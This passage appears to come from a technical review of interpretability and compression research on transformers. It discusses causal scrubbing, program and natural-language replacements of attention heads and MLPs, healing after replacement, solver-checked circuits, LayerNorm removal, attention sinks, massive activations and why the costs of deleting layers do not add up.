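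A network can also look inexplicable because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, with no simple pattern. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the pattern becomes simple when each number is replaced with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. The network multiplies by adding these exponents on a circle. For example, with a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, the number 2 is $3^2$ and the number 4 is $3^4$. Adding the exponents gives $3^6$, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, as does 2 × 4.

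*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) automates the search for such explanations in small transformers trained on formal tasks. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The method often recovered a short program from models that could handle longer inputs than those in their training data, but it failed on models that couldn't. The paper suggests that these models have no simple program to recover, although a failed search can't prove this.

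### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can rarely write a formula for every part of a language model. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, describes a test for less complete explanations. The explanation has to state which parts of the model compute which quantities and which parts don't matter, but it doesn't have to produce any activations. Researchers use the explanation to work out which activations should be interchangeable across inputs, then make as many of these swaps as it allows.

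Suppose that a network receives three numbers and answers "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and a further component C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test goes backwards from the output:

1. Only the answer should matter at D, so draw a random input with the same answer, such as (1, 9, 2).
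2. On that input, A should find "no" and B should find "yes". For each of them, draw a new input that gives the same finding, such as (2, 7, 8) for A and (0, 5, 1) for B.
3. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 2 and take the other two numbers from a random input. Treat B in the same way, keeping the 5.
4. Run C on another random input.
5. Compute D from these mismatched parts and measure the loss against the original answer. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the average with the intact model's loss.

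If A really checks whether the first number is greater than 4, the hypothesis wrongly treats 4 and 8 as equivalent. Some swaps will then change A's output, and the average loss will probably rise.

Redwood Research reports the result on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled answers. One test used a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers hypothesized that two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. When they added an account of how the first two heads get their information to the hypothesis, it scored 88%. Adding an account of the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%.

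In a two-layer language model, the researchers tested a simple account of how induction heads copy from earlier text. The account described the heads' main behaviour correctly but recovered only 35% of their benefit to the model on real text. This rose to 86% after the researchers let the heads compare three tokens in a row instead of one, allowed more information from the first layer, and treated three first-layer heads as a special case.

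A high score means little unless the hypothesis is specific. If the hypothesis allows a component to depend on the entire input, that component is never swapped and can't lower the score. The method also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It requires exact matches, which is awkward for quantities that vary continuously, and some hypotheses require matching texts that the data don't contain.

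A false hypothesis can pass the test if its errors cancel. Suppose a model reads two random bits and always outputs the first, while the correct answer is 1 only when the bits differ. The model is right half the time. If the hypothesis is that only the second bit matters, the test replaces the first bit at random, and the model is still right half the time. The average loss is unchanged, even though the model actually uses only the first bit. Comparing the loss on each input separately would reveal the error. Redwood Research suggests a related remedy, in which an adversary adds the details to the hypothesis that change the result most.

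Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the Redwood Research post, said in a later comment on it that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. In his view, nobody has yet produced a very faithful explanation of a model that isn't a toy. Another commenter had applied the method to the modular addition network and found that the explanation of that network held up quite well.

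### Descriptions in plain English

A written explanation is easier to produce than a formula but harder to substitute for a component. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced an MLP in Pythia-160M with a transcoder, the wider and sparser substitute described earlier. They had a language model write a one-sentence explanation of each of the transcoder's 32,768 features. A second language model then read the explanations and the text and estimated how active each feature should be, and these estimates replaced the real activations.

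The model did about as well as when the MLP's output was set to zero. Its loss matched that of a version of Pythia trained on 10–15% of the data. The transcoder caused part of the damage, since using it with its real activations raised the loss to that of a version trained on about 25% of the data.

The main difficulty was false positives. Only 32 features should be active at any token. If the second model correctly marked 99% of the inactive ones as inactive, it would still activate about 327 by mistake, ten times the correct number. In practice it marked about 80% correctly, which means more than 6,500 mistakes. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the estimates so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, but this also switched off many features that the second model had correctly identified.

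Tigges and colleagues had better results with descriptions of neurons, but they replaced the strong activations of only one neuron at a time, so false alarms couldn't build up across thousands of features. A description that predicts when one neuron is active can still be too imprecise to help run a layer.

### Programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) wrote explanations in code instead of English. They recorded how each attention head in four models distributed its attention over simple children's stories. They gave a language model a summary of each head's strongest links and asked it to write a Python program that would predict the head's attention from the text alone. The language model revised each program once after receiving examples of the program's best and worst predictions. The final 1,664 programs, one for each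 head, cost about \$150 to produce.

They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention weights (intersection over union):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ and $\hat A_{ij}$ is the program's prediction. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts everything on the first, the score is $0.7/1.3 = 0.54$. In general, a program that puts a share $\delta$ of the attention in the wrong place scores $(1-\delta)/(1+\delta)$. A score of 0.69 therefore corresponds to about 18% of the attention being misplaced.

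For each head, Hayes and colleagues used whichever program in the library fitted best. That program had been written for a different head 96% of the time in GPT-2 small and 99.9% of the time in TinyLlama-1.1B. Many heads in GPT-2 matched programs that attend mainly to the first token, which is called an attention sink because it receives attention that has no useful target elsewhere.

Next, they installed the programs in three of the models, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on the stories by as little as 16% on average. They compared this with two controls. In one, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammar-based program for a head that attends to the first token. In the other, they set the head's output to zero.

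| | GPT-2 small | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 704 | 672 |
| Average overlap, main text | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Average overlap, appendix | 0.61 | 0.67 | Not given |
| Perplexity, programs against deletion | Programs better at every level | No difference below about a quarter of heads | Programs better at every level |
| Accuracy on question sets, programs against deletion | Little difference up to about half of heads | Little difference up to about a third | Programs better |

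The paper doesn't explain why its two sets of overlap scores differ. The lower set agrees with the improvements the paper reports elsewhere from choosing the best program in the library.

Replacing the first 5–10% of heads with programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. This shows that the choice of program matters, but it is an easy control to beat. A head that usually attends to the first token may add little to the residual stream, and a wrong program can make it add misleading information from other words. The categories also overlapped too much to pass the paper's own check that they were distinct.

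Deletion is the more informative control. In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. Hayes and colleagues suggest that many of these heads are attention sinks, which the model hardly needs. Successfully replacing such a head doesn't confirm the program, because deleting the head works equally well. The same problem applies to the claim that programs can replace 30–40% of heads without hurting accuracy on six sets of questions, since deleting up to that share of heads in GPT-2 had much the same effect. The paper nevertheless concludes that its method almost completely captures the functional role of up to 30–40% of heads.

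The programs' advantage in perplexity is better evidence, but zero ablation also removes a head's constant output. A head that always attends to the first token may add nearly the same vector each time, and a program that attends to that token would restore this vector. Comparing the programs with each head's average output would show whether they also capture the part of the output that varies with the text.

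Even a perfect program would explain only part of a head, because it replaces only the queries and keys. The original value and output weights still determine what information the head moves. In GPT-2 small, the queries and keys make up a sixth of a layer's weights, so installing programs in a quarter of the heads replaces only about 4% of all the layers' weights. But the programs take only the text as input, so when one works in a late layer, it shows that the head's attention didn't depend on anything complicated from earlier layers.

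### What healing does to the test

Installing a program in a component's place usually causes some damage, which fine-tuning can repair. What a successful repair shows depends on which weights fine-tuning could change.

| Weights that change after installation | What success shows |
|---|---|
| None | The explanation fits the model as it was trained |
| Only those that carry the program's output | The program can do the job in the original network once its output has the right strength and direction |
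| All of them | A model of similar ability can exist with the program in place, whether or not it uses the program |

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, encountered the problem in the last row with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters, trained to close a quotation with the correct mark, single or double. Somani replaced the attention patterns of the relevant heads with short programs and then healed the whole model. In one run, the healed model's predictions came within $7.4\times10^{-6}$ nats of the target. But Somani could remove the program without changing the answers, because healing had trained the rest of the network to work without it.

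Somani next changed the training objective to penalise the model for doing well with the programs removed. Each program became important, but part of their work moved to another head in a higher layer. The small model came to depend on its programs only after Somani made the objective stricter and put a program in that head too.

This approach failed at the scale of GPT-2 small. Somani used a model whose attention gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero, and installed programs in two heads, 7.11 (layer 7, head 11) and 9.0. The test used 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark. After healing, the model eventually answered all of them correctly, but its answers stayed the same when Somani removed both programs.

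An audit of the original model showed why.

| Model | Part removed | Correct answers out of 1,280 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Both heads | 1,256 |
| Original | The whole proposed circuit | 710 |
| Programs installed, no training | Both programs | 1,256 |
| Programs installed, all weights healed | Both programs | 1,280 |
| Programs installed, only their own weights trained | Both programs | 1,256 |

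The model already had a backup route that worked for 98.1% of the prompts, so healing only had to extend it to the remaining 24. If Somani had tested only the healed model with the programs in place, the explanation would have seemed completely successful.

To prevent this, Somani froze every weight outside the program heads. Suppose the score for the correct mark is $r + gp$, where $r$ comes from the rest of the network, $p$ is the program's output and $g$ is an adjustable gain. Healing the whole model can raise $r$ until the program is unnecessary. If only $g$ can change, $r$ stays the same, so training can't create a new route around the program, although it can't remove an existing one either. Somani also recorded digital fingerprints of the frozen weights to confirm that they hadn't changed.

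Adjusting one gain for each of the two heads was enough to get all 1,280 answers right. Somani's final version adjusted the heads' value and output weights instead. Perplexity on ordinary web text was 25.6, up from 24.7 before the programs were inserted.

### A circuit checked by a solver

With the model in this form, Somani could prove statements about part of it. The final circuit goes from the token vectors through the first MLP to the program in head 7.11, and from there to the output. It has the same general shape as the string-closing mechanism that Gao and colleagues found in their sparse model. With everything else set to zero, the circuit chooses the correct mark for all 1,280 prompts. Without the program, it gets 640 right, which is no better than guessing.

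Somani used exact arithmetic in a form that a solver can check. A solver is a program that either proves a logical statement or returns a counterexample. The proof shows that the circuit always agrees with a written rule, that irrelevant changes to the prompt don't alter its choice, that each of its three connections is necessary for some prompts, and that small disturbances to the final stream don't change the result.

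The last property covers infinitely many cases, so running the model on a list of examples couldn't establish it. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct mark over the other in logits, and let $u$ and $u'$ be their rows in the output matrix. Changing every coordinate of the stream by at most $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon\sum_i |u_i - u'_i|$. The choice is therefore safe as long as

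$$\epsilon < \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_i - u'_i|}.$$

With a lead of 3 and a sum of 150, the limit is 0.02. The smallest limit for any of the 1,280 prompts was 0.0151, above the required 0.01.

A solver can also find errors that examples miss. In a separate experiment based on Gao and colleagues' circuits, a proposed program agreed with the quotation circuit on every example used to select it. The solver then found an input on which they disagreed. Given a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one.

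Somani states that the proof applies only to a modified model and a fixed list of prompts, and the paper reports a counterexample outside that list. The proof also doesn't show that the original heads computed what the programs compute. In the complete model, the old backup route still works, so the program is sufficient for the task but mostly unnecessary.

The method may not extend easily to other behaviour. Choosing between square and curly closing brackets requires the same kind of rule as choosing between quotation marks. But a small bracket circuit that was correct on all the prompts used to find it failed on 9 of 256 new ones. The only version that passed a final test of 512 new prompts needed all 144 heads. How simple a rule is therefore doesn't determine how many parts of the network carry it out.

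### Removing the normalisation from GPT-2

Healing can also make it seem that a component never did anything. GPT-2 uses a form of normalisation called LayerNorm, which divides the stream at each position by its standard deviation $\sigma$. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average $\bar\sigma$:

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma},$$

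where $\mu$ is the mean of the stream's entries. The new operation is linear, so it can merge with the weights of the next sublayer. There is reason to expect that this might work, since $\sigma$ varies little from token to token except at the start of a text and at markers between texts.

Making the change everywhere at once left the model with a loss far above 20, worse than the loss of about 10.8 it would get by giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability. Fine-tuning afterwards didn't fix this. The model did recover when Heimersheim changed the normalisations a few at a time, with fine-tuning in between. The whole process used about 500 million tokens.

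| GPT-2 small | Loss on web text | Loss on a broader collection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 |
| Fine-tuned, with normalisation | 2.966 | 2.850 |
| Fine-tuned, without normalisation | 3.000 | 2.900 |

On web text, the model without normalisation did better than the original. The middle row shows that fine-tuning caused the improvement and that removing the normalisation worsened performance by 0.034. Balogh's experiment with four matrices can mislead in the same way.

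The original model scored 29.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, and the model without normalisation scored 29.5%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had little accuracy to lose. HellaSwag is also one of the six question sets that Hayes and colleagues used for GPT-2, which may be one reason deleting heads seemed to do so little harm in their tests.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On web text, the loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in models fine-tuned for the same amount with normalisation kept. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Somani later removed LayerNorm from the GPT-2-sized model in the quotation experiment, which raised the loss by 0.009.

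Their results show that a model can perform nearly as well without normalisation, but not that normalisation did nothing in the original model, which stopped working when the normalisation changed all at once. Further fine-tuning didn't close the remaining gap, so normalisation seems to provide a small benefit that the rest of the network can't replace.

The network also changed internally as it adapted. In GPT-2 Medium with normalisation, the stream at the first token grew to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times the length at other tokens. Without normalisation, it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues added a training penalty to encourage streams of similar length, but the change at the first token also occurred without it.

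The largest model had a more serious problem. On the broader collection of text, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). A very small number of passages caused almost all the difference. They came from material with symbols that rarely appear in web text, and the model assigned extremely high probability to wrong answers on them.

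All the models without normalisation were overconfident, partly for a known reason. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP write large vectors that affect all the logits about equally. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but these vectors also lengthen the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and brings the logits closer together. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of the probability between them. Doubling the divisor reduces the logits to 2 and 1, and the first token's share falls to 73%.

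Baroni and colleagues took the three strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium and replaced each one's activation with its average. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalisation. Normalisation therefore served a specific function together with these neurons in the original model, even though fine-tuning could produce a similar loss without normalisation.

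## What makes one layer cheaper to replace than another

Deleting a layer, fitting a matrix to it and writing a program for it all affect the rest of the model by changing the vector added to the residual stream. The resulting damage varies enormously, even between layers of the same model. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) deleted single layers of Llama 2-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.47 when intact. Deleting layer 12 (counting from 0) raised perplexity by 0.22, while deleting layer 0 or layer 1 ruined the model.

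### How an error travels through later layers

Suppose that a replacement adds $\tilde u_l$ where layer $l$ would have added $u_l$. The error in the stream just after the layer is

$$e_{l+1} = \tilde u_l - u_l,$$

which is $-u_l$ for a deletion. Every later layer $k$ passes this error on, and it also changes its own update because its input has changed. For small errors,

$$e_{k+1} \approx (I + J_k)\,e_k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_L \approx (I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{l+1})\,e_{l+1},$$

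where $J_k$ is the derivative of layer $k$'s update with respect to the stream entering it. Attention can carry an error from one position to another, so $e$ stands for the errors at all positions joined into one long vector.

The final normalisation and output matrix turn $e_L$ into a change $\delta$ in the logits. If $p$ is the intact model's prediction, the KL divergence at a position is approximately

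$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta), \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

For a small error, the divergence is approximately half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. There is no first-order term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the error is zero. Doubling a small error therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for an error in the residual stream.

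The length of the error matters only relative to the length of the stream, because every later sublayer and the final output step normalise the stream first. The error's direction also matters, because normalisation cancels an error that points along the stream, and an error that raises all logits equally does not change the loss. The factors $I + J_k$ can also stretch or shrink the error on its way to the output.

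A small example shows how a shorter error can do more damage. Two tokens are equally likely, and the first token's lead in logits is the sum of two coordinates of the stream. Most of the stream's length lies in other coordinates. We replace layer 1 and keep layer 2, which removes 80% of any error in the first coordinate but adds three times any error in the second.

| | Replacement A | Replacement B |
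|---|---|---|
| Error after layer 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Error after layer 2 | (0.2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Change in the lead | 0.2 | 2 |
| Estimated KL divergence | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Exact KL divergence | 0.005 | 0.434 |

Replacement B's error is half as long as replacement A's but does 87 times as much damage. If the stream were four times as long throughout, layer 2 would respond to the errors a quarter as strongly, and the final normalisation would divide by a number four times as large. A would still change the lead by 0.2, because layer 2 would remove less of its error, but B would change it by only 0.22.

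### Update size and similarity

The simplest predictor is the length of a layer's update divided by the length of the stream. Block Influence, the similarity score that Men and colleagues used for pruning, instead measures how much the update changes the stream's direction. An update that doubles the stream without changing its direction therefore has a relative size of 1 but a Block Influence of 0. Neither measure accounts for how later layers affect the error introduced by replacing the layer.

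Basu and colleagues compared these predictors, and one of their own based on a ratio $\rho$, with the rise in perplexity from deleting single layers.

| Predictor | Llama 2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the update | Not reported | 0.48 |
| Block Influence | Not significant | Not significant |
| Distance of $\rho$ from 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 (not significant) |

Even the best correlations here leave most of the differences between layers unexplained.

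### Error propagation

To measure $\rho$, Basu and colleagues add a small error to the token vectors at the bottom of the model and follow it upwards. At layer $t$,

$$\rho_t = \left(\frac{\lVert e_{t+1}\rVert}{\lVert e_t\rVert}\right)^2\left(\frac{\lVert h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_{t+1}\rVert}\right)^2.$$

The first factor is the growth of the error, and the second is the effect of the stream's growth. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the squared length of the error grows about 31-fold and that of the stream grows 123-fold, so $\rho$ is 0.25. The layer enlarges the error, but the relative error shrinks because the stream grows more.

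One proposal is to delete layers whose $\rho$ is close to 1, since these neither amplify nor damp relative errors. For 21 of the 31 layers tested in Llama 2-7B, deleting any one of them raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Layer 12 raised it the least and had the $\rho$ closest to 1, at 1.04. Deleting either layer 0 or layer 1 severely damages the model, but layer 0 had a $\rho$ of 9.41 and layer 1 only 1.13.

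The derivation suggests why the score is a weak guide. A layer's $\rho$ describes what the layer does to errors that arose before it, but the damage from deleting the layer depends on the error that the deletion creates and on what later layers do to that error. Basu and colleagues' compression tests fit this account. When they compressed single components, the similarity of the model's representations to the originals had a correlation of −0.44 with the product of all the later layers' $\rho$ values and −0.07 with the layer's own $\rho$.

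The score did better when they deleted several layers at once. It chose none of the eight layers that Block Influence chose.

| Eight layers of Llama 2-7B chosen by | Layers deleted | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Influence | 21, 23–29 | 25.3 | 59.9% |
| Distance of $\rho$ from 1 | 7, 9–14, 30 | 16.2 | 58.3% |
| An equal blend of both | 10–14, 24, 26, 30 | 14.2 | 60.0% |

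The accuracies come from 300 questions on each of four benchmarks, so the differences between them are within the noise. The perplexities differ much more, but $\rho$ doesn't give the lower perplexity on every model. With four layers deleted from Mistral-7B, Block Influence gave 8.2 and $\rho$ gave 9.0. Basu and colleagues also report that 11.6 is the best possible perplexity with eight layers deleted from Llama 2-7B, based on an exhaustive search. That search would have had to test 7.9 million pruned models, so the figure needs checking.

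### Depth

The position of the layers that are easiest to replace varies by model, so deleting from the top is not always a good choice. In Llama 2-7B these layers are in the middle, while in Mistral-7B they are deep but not at the very top, at about layers 23 to 27. Deleting the last four layers works tolerably in Llama 2-7B, where it gives a perplexity of 9.7, compared with 8.6 for deleting the four layers that $\rho$ selects. Deleting the last four gives 62 in Mistral-7B and 2,467 in Qwen3.5-2B.

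Skipping attention sublayers can also reduce accuracy much less than skipping the MLPs at the same depth. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) skipped sublayers in the last third of Llama 2-13B. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 58.5% to 56.8% without the attention sublayers, to 48.2% without the MLPs and to 45.4% without either. Much of the reported redundancy of deep layers may therefore be redundancy of their attention sublayers.

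### Attention sinks

A possible reason is that many deep heads have no useful information to copy from other tokens. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is useful, many heads put their weight on an attention sink, usually the start-of-text token. The sink's value vector is often close to zero, so such a head adds very little to the residual stream, and deleting it creates only a short error vector.

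In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave each attention head in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B a sink score, which is the head's average attention to the first token. They then zeroed one head at a time. Removing a head with a high score hardly ever changed accuracy on MMLU exam questions, while removing one with a low score sometimes did. High scores were most common in the deeper layers.

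Removing a single head from a model with 1,024 usually does little harm, so removing many together is a better test. When Sok and colleagues removed the highest-scoring eighth of the heads, average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B. An established pruning method that uses weights and activations gave 59.4% and 61.8%, respectively. But Qwen3-4B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 86.1% to 31.7%, so heads that looked like idle sinks on the multiple-choice questions were evidently needed for the maths problems.

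The score is less useful for choosing whole layers, since it contains no information about the MLP. Averaging it over each layer's heads was the best of six ways to choose an eighth of Gemma-3-4B's layers to delete. But in Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the eight highest-scoring layers raised perplexity from 7.7 to 2,018. When Kim and colleagues deleted seven layers of the same model, chosen by how much damage their removal did, perplexity was only 13.1. The score is also less reliable in early layers. Some early layers in Llama-3.1-8B have high sink scores, but removing their heads sometimes lowers accuracy. Sok and colleagues suggest that sinks gather in deep layers because the model's representations have largely settled by then, so more heads have nothing to add. Their evidence for this hypothesis is correlational.

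### Early layers that create massive activations

A head can use the first token as a sink only if that token reliably attracts attention, and in many models an early layer makes this happen. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few entries of the stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In the middle of Llama 2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 entries in a short text are this large, and they occur in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the output of the second layer and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

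Setting these four numbers to zero where they first appear made Llama 2-7B's perplexity too large to compute. Zeroing four ordinary entries instead had no effect. Replacing the four numbers with their averages left perplexity at 5.47, so the model needs them, but they can stay the same from one text to another. From the third layer on, attention concentrates on the tokens where they occur.

Later studies worked out the mechanism. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the large values in Llama 2-7B to the second layer's MLP. For the affected coordinates, the MLP's output is approximately

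$$\lambda\,(s\cdot x)^2,$$

where $x$ is the normalised stream, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is very large. Few tokens point along $s$. The first token does, almost whatever word it is, because it can attend only to itself, and early attention therefore applies the same fixed matrix to it on every text. Once the large values are present, normalisation shrinks everything else in that token's vector towards zero. Its keys become nearly identical on every text, and many heads learn queries that match them. An MLP near the top of the stack later adds the opposite values and cancels the spike.

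*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies such a layer in several model families. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7. The layer's normalisation and MLP together amplify the first token, and the attention sinks begin in the next layer.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence from an experiment on Llama 3 8B that removed only what the first layer's MLP adds at the first token. Normally, 85–100% of heads in the affected layers use that token as a sink, but after the removal no head in any layer did.

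Losing the sink can do damage at every position. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, whose value vector is zero, and the other 10% to the remaining tokens. If the first token stops attracting attention, the other tokens' weights grow tenfold, and so does the vector that the head adds to the stream. This happens in many heads in almost every later layer, and the resulting error is far too large for a first-order expansion to describe.

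The two layers whose deletion ruins Llama 2-7B therefore probably matter for different reasons. Deleting the first gives later layers token vectors that they weren't trained to use. Deleting the second removes the massive activations. It also removes the step that Busigin and Pinter found joins word pieces, which may account for part of the damage. But losing that step can't be the main cause, since zeroing four numbers is enough to ruin the model. Deleting a layer like this does severe damage, but a fixed vector could replace much of what the layer supplies, because that part is constant.

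Other models with massive activations don't depend on them. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zeroing experiment on a wide range of models, with these results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, massive activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama 2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
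| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the values with their averages did almost no harm in any of the models. Owen and colleagues found nothing that clearly separates the models that collapse from those that don't. Collapse was somewhat more common where the values rise abruptly, stay flat and then fall abruptly, but Gemma-7B collapses without that pattern. The 2026 study *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* similarly found that zeroing a handful of very large weights ruins some models and does nothing to others, including Gemma-2-9B-it.

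Sinks also don't require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisations. Adding a second normalisation after each sublayer cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the share of sinks barely changed (from 46.0% to 44.7%) and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also disputes that massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that sinks and massive activations both limit how much attention mixes tokens. Language modelling therefore doesn't seem to require the dependence on one early layer, which seems to result from the usual design.

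### Why single-layer costs do not add up

Many pruning methods score layers one at a time and add up the scores. *EvoPress* (2024) gave early examples where a compressed model with a lower total error score performed worse than one with a higher total.

Costs would fail to add even if the layers had no influence on each other. If deleting layers $i$ and $j$ changes the logits by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$, and the changes simply add, the joint cost is

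$$\tfrac12(\delta_i+\delta_j)^\top F(\delta_i+\delta_j) = c_i + c_j + \delta_i^\top F\,\delta_j,$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the separate costs. Suppose that two tokens are equally likely and that each deletion changes the lead of one over the other by 0.4. Each costs 0.02 nats alone. Together they cost 0.08 if they push in the same direction and nothing if they push in opposite directions.

Xu and Yu (2026), in *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?*, separate this effect from real interaction, in which deleting one layer changes what another computes. They estimate the effect by adding up the logit changes measured for single replacements, and they attribute the remainder to interaction. The split depends on the choice to add logits, so it is a diagnostic and not a causal analysis.

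Xu and Yu ran most of their tests on image transformers with 12 layers. In DeiT-S, 90% of 400 random combinations of two to six replacements did more damage than the sum of the damage from each replacement alone. The combined damage differed from that sum by an average of 17% for layers at most two apart and 3% for more distant layers. At the heaviest compression, choosing layers by summed scores gave accuracy 5.8 to 17.5 percentage points lower than a method that measures pairs. Forbidding more than two removals in any three adjacent layers reduced this gap to between 0.7 and 5.2 points.

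Su and colleagues ran the most thorough test in language models. They divided the layers of four models into groups of one or two and tested every way of removing up to six groups (four in the largest model), which produced about 53,000 pruned models. In Qwen3-1.7B, the measured effect of removing two groups together differed from the sum of their separate effects by an average of 21% of the measured effect. For six groups, the difference averaged 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 7% for two groups to 25% for six.

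Two opposite effects produced these gaps. In each model, three to five groups, usually the earliest, more than doubled perplexity when deleted alone. Deleting two of these together did much less damage than the sum of their separate effects, because a model that already fails can't get much worse. Among the other groups, deleting two nearby ones did more damage than the sum, and this excess faded over roughly three to six layers of distance. The excess remained when Su and colleagues replaced the layers with their average updates instead of deleting them, so the loss of those averages doesn't explain it.

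Deleting a contiguous block of layers is therefore a poor choice. When four or more groups were deleted, deleting the best contiguous block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than deleting the best combination, which always consisted of two or three separate runs of adjacent groups. This may also be why the blended score of Basu and colleagues did better than Block Influence, whose eight layers were nearly contiguous.

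The best layers to delete change when something replaces them. Su and colleagues fitted one matrix to each run of deleted layers, as Shopkhoev and colleagues had done. Each matrix approximates the joint effect of its run, including much of the interaction between the layers, so the best combination becomes one block, or one block and a short second run. In Llama-3.1-8B with six groups deleted, the best layers for deletion without replacement gave a perplexity of 84, which fell to 44 when matrices replaced them. Choosing the layers with the matrices already in place gave 35. The error from replacing a layer therefore depends on what replaces it and on what else is missing.

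The same study supports the role of direction in the derivation. Su and colleagues ranked blocks by the error left after fitting the matrix. The plain length of this error gave inconsistent rankings across models. They obtained a useful score by weighting the error with the gradient $g_t$ of the loss at each token $t$,

$$\sum_t (g_t\cdot e_t)^2,$$

which counts an error only in so far as the loss responds to its direction.

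### Differences that remain unexplained

Nobody has explained why Gemma-3-4B depends on its massive activations and Gemma-3-12B doesn't, or why $\rho$ helps predict how much deleting a layer harms the model in Llama 2-7B but not in Mistral-7B. The predictors also don't explain why a few layers in the middle or upper stack, such as layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B, matter so much for mathematics.

It is also unclear why deleting two neighbouring layers does more damage than the sum of deleting each alone. Patrawala and colleagues found that successive updates often partly oppose each other. That effect alone should make the combined damage slightly less than the sum, because once the first layer is gone, the opposing part of the second layer's update has nothing left to oppose. The errors from the two deletions may push the logits the same way, or each layer may make up for the loss of its neighbour.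 Applying Xu and Yu's split to every pair of layers in a language model could help to decide between these explanations.

An experiment on single layers could separate the reasons why some are hard to replace. For each layer, researchers would record the error from deleting it, then run the model with four different changes at the same place.

| Change made after the layer | What it isolates |
|---|---|
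| The real error | The full cost of deletion |
| Random errors of the same length at each position | Size and average amplification, without the particular direction |
| The real error, except at the tokens with massive activations | The cost that doesn't come from losing the spike |
| The layer's average update in place of its real one | The cost of losing what varies with the text |

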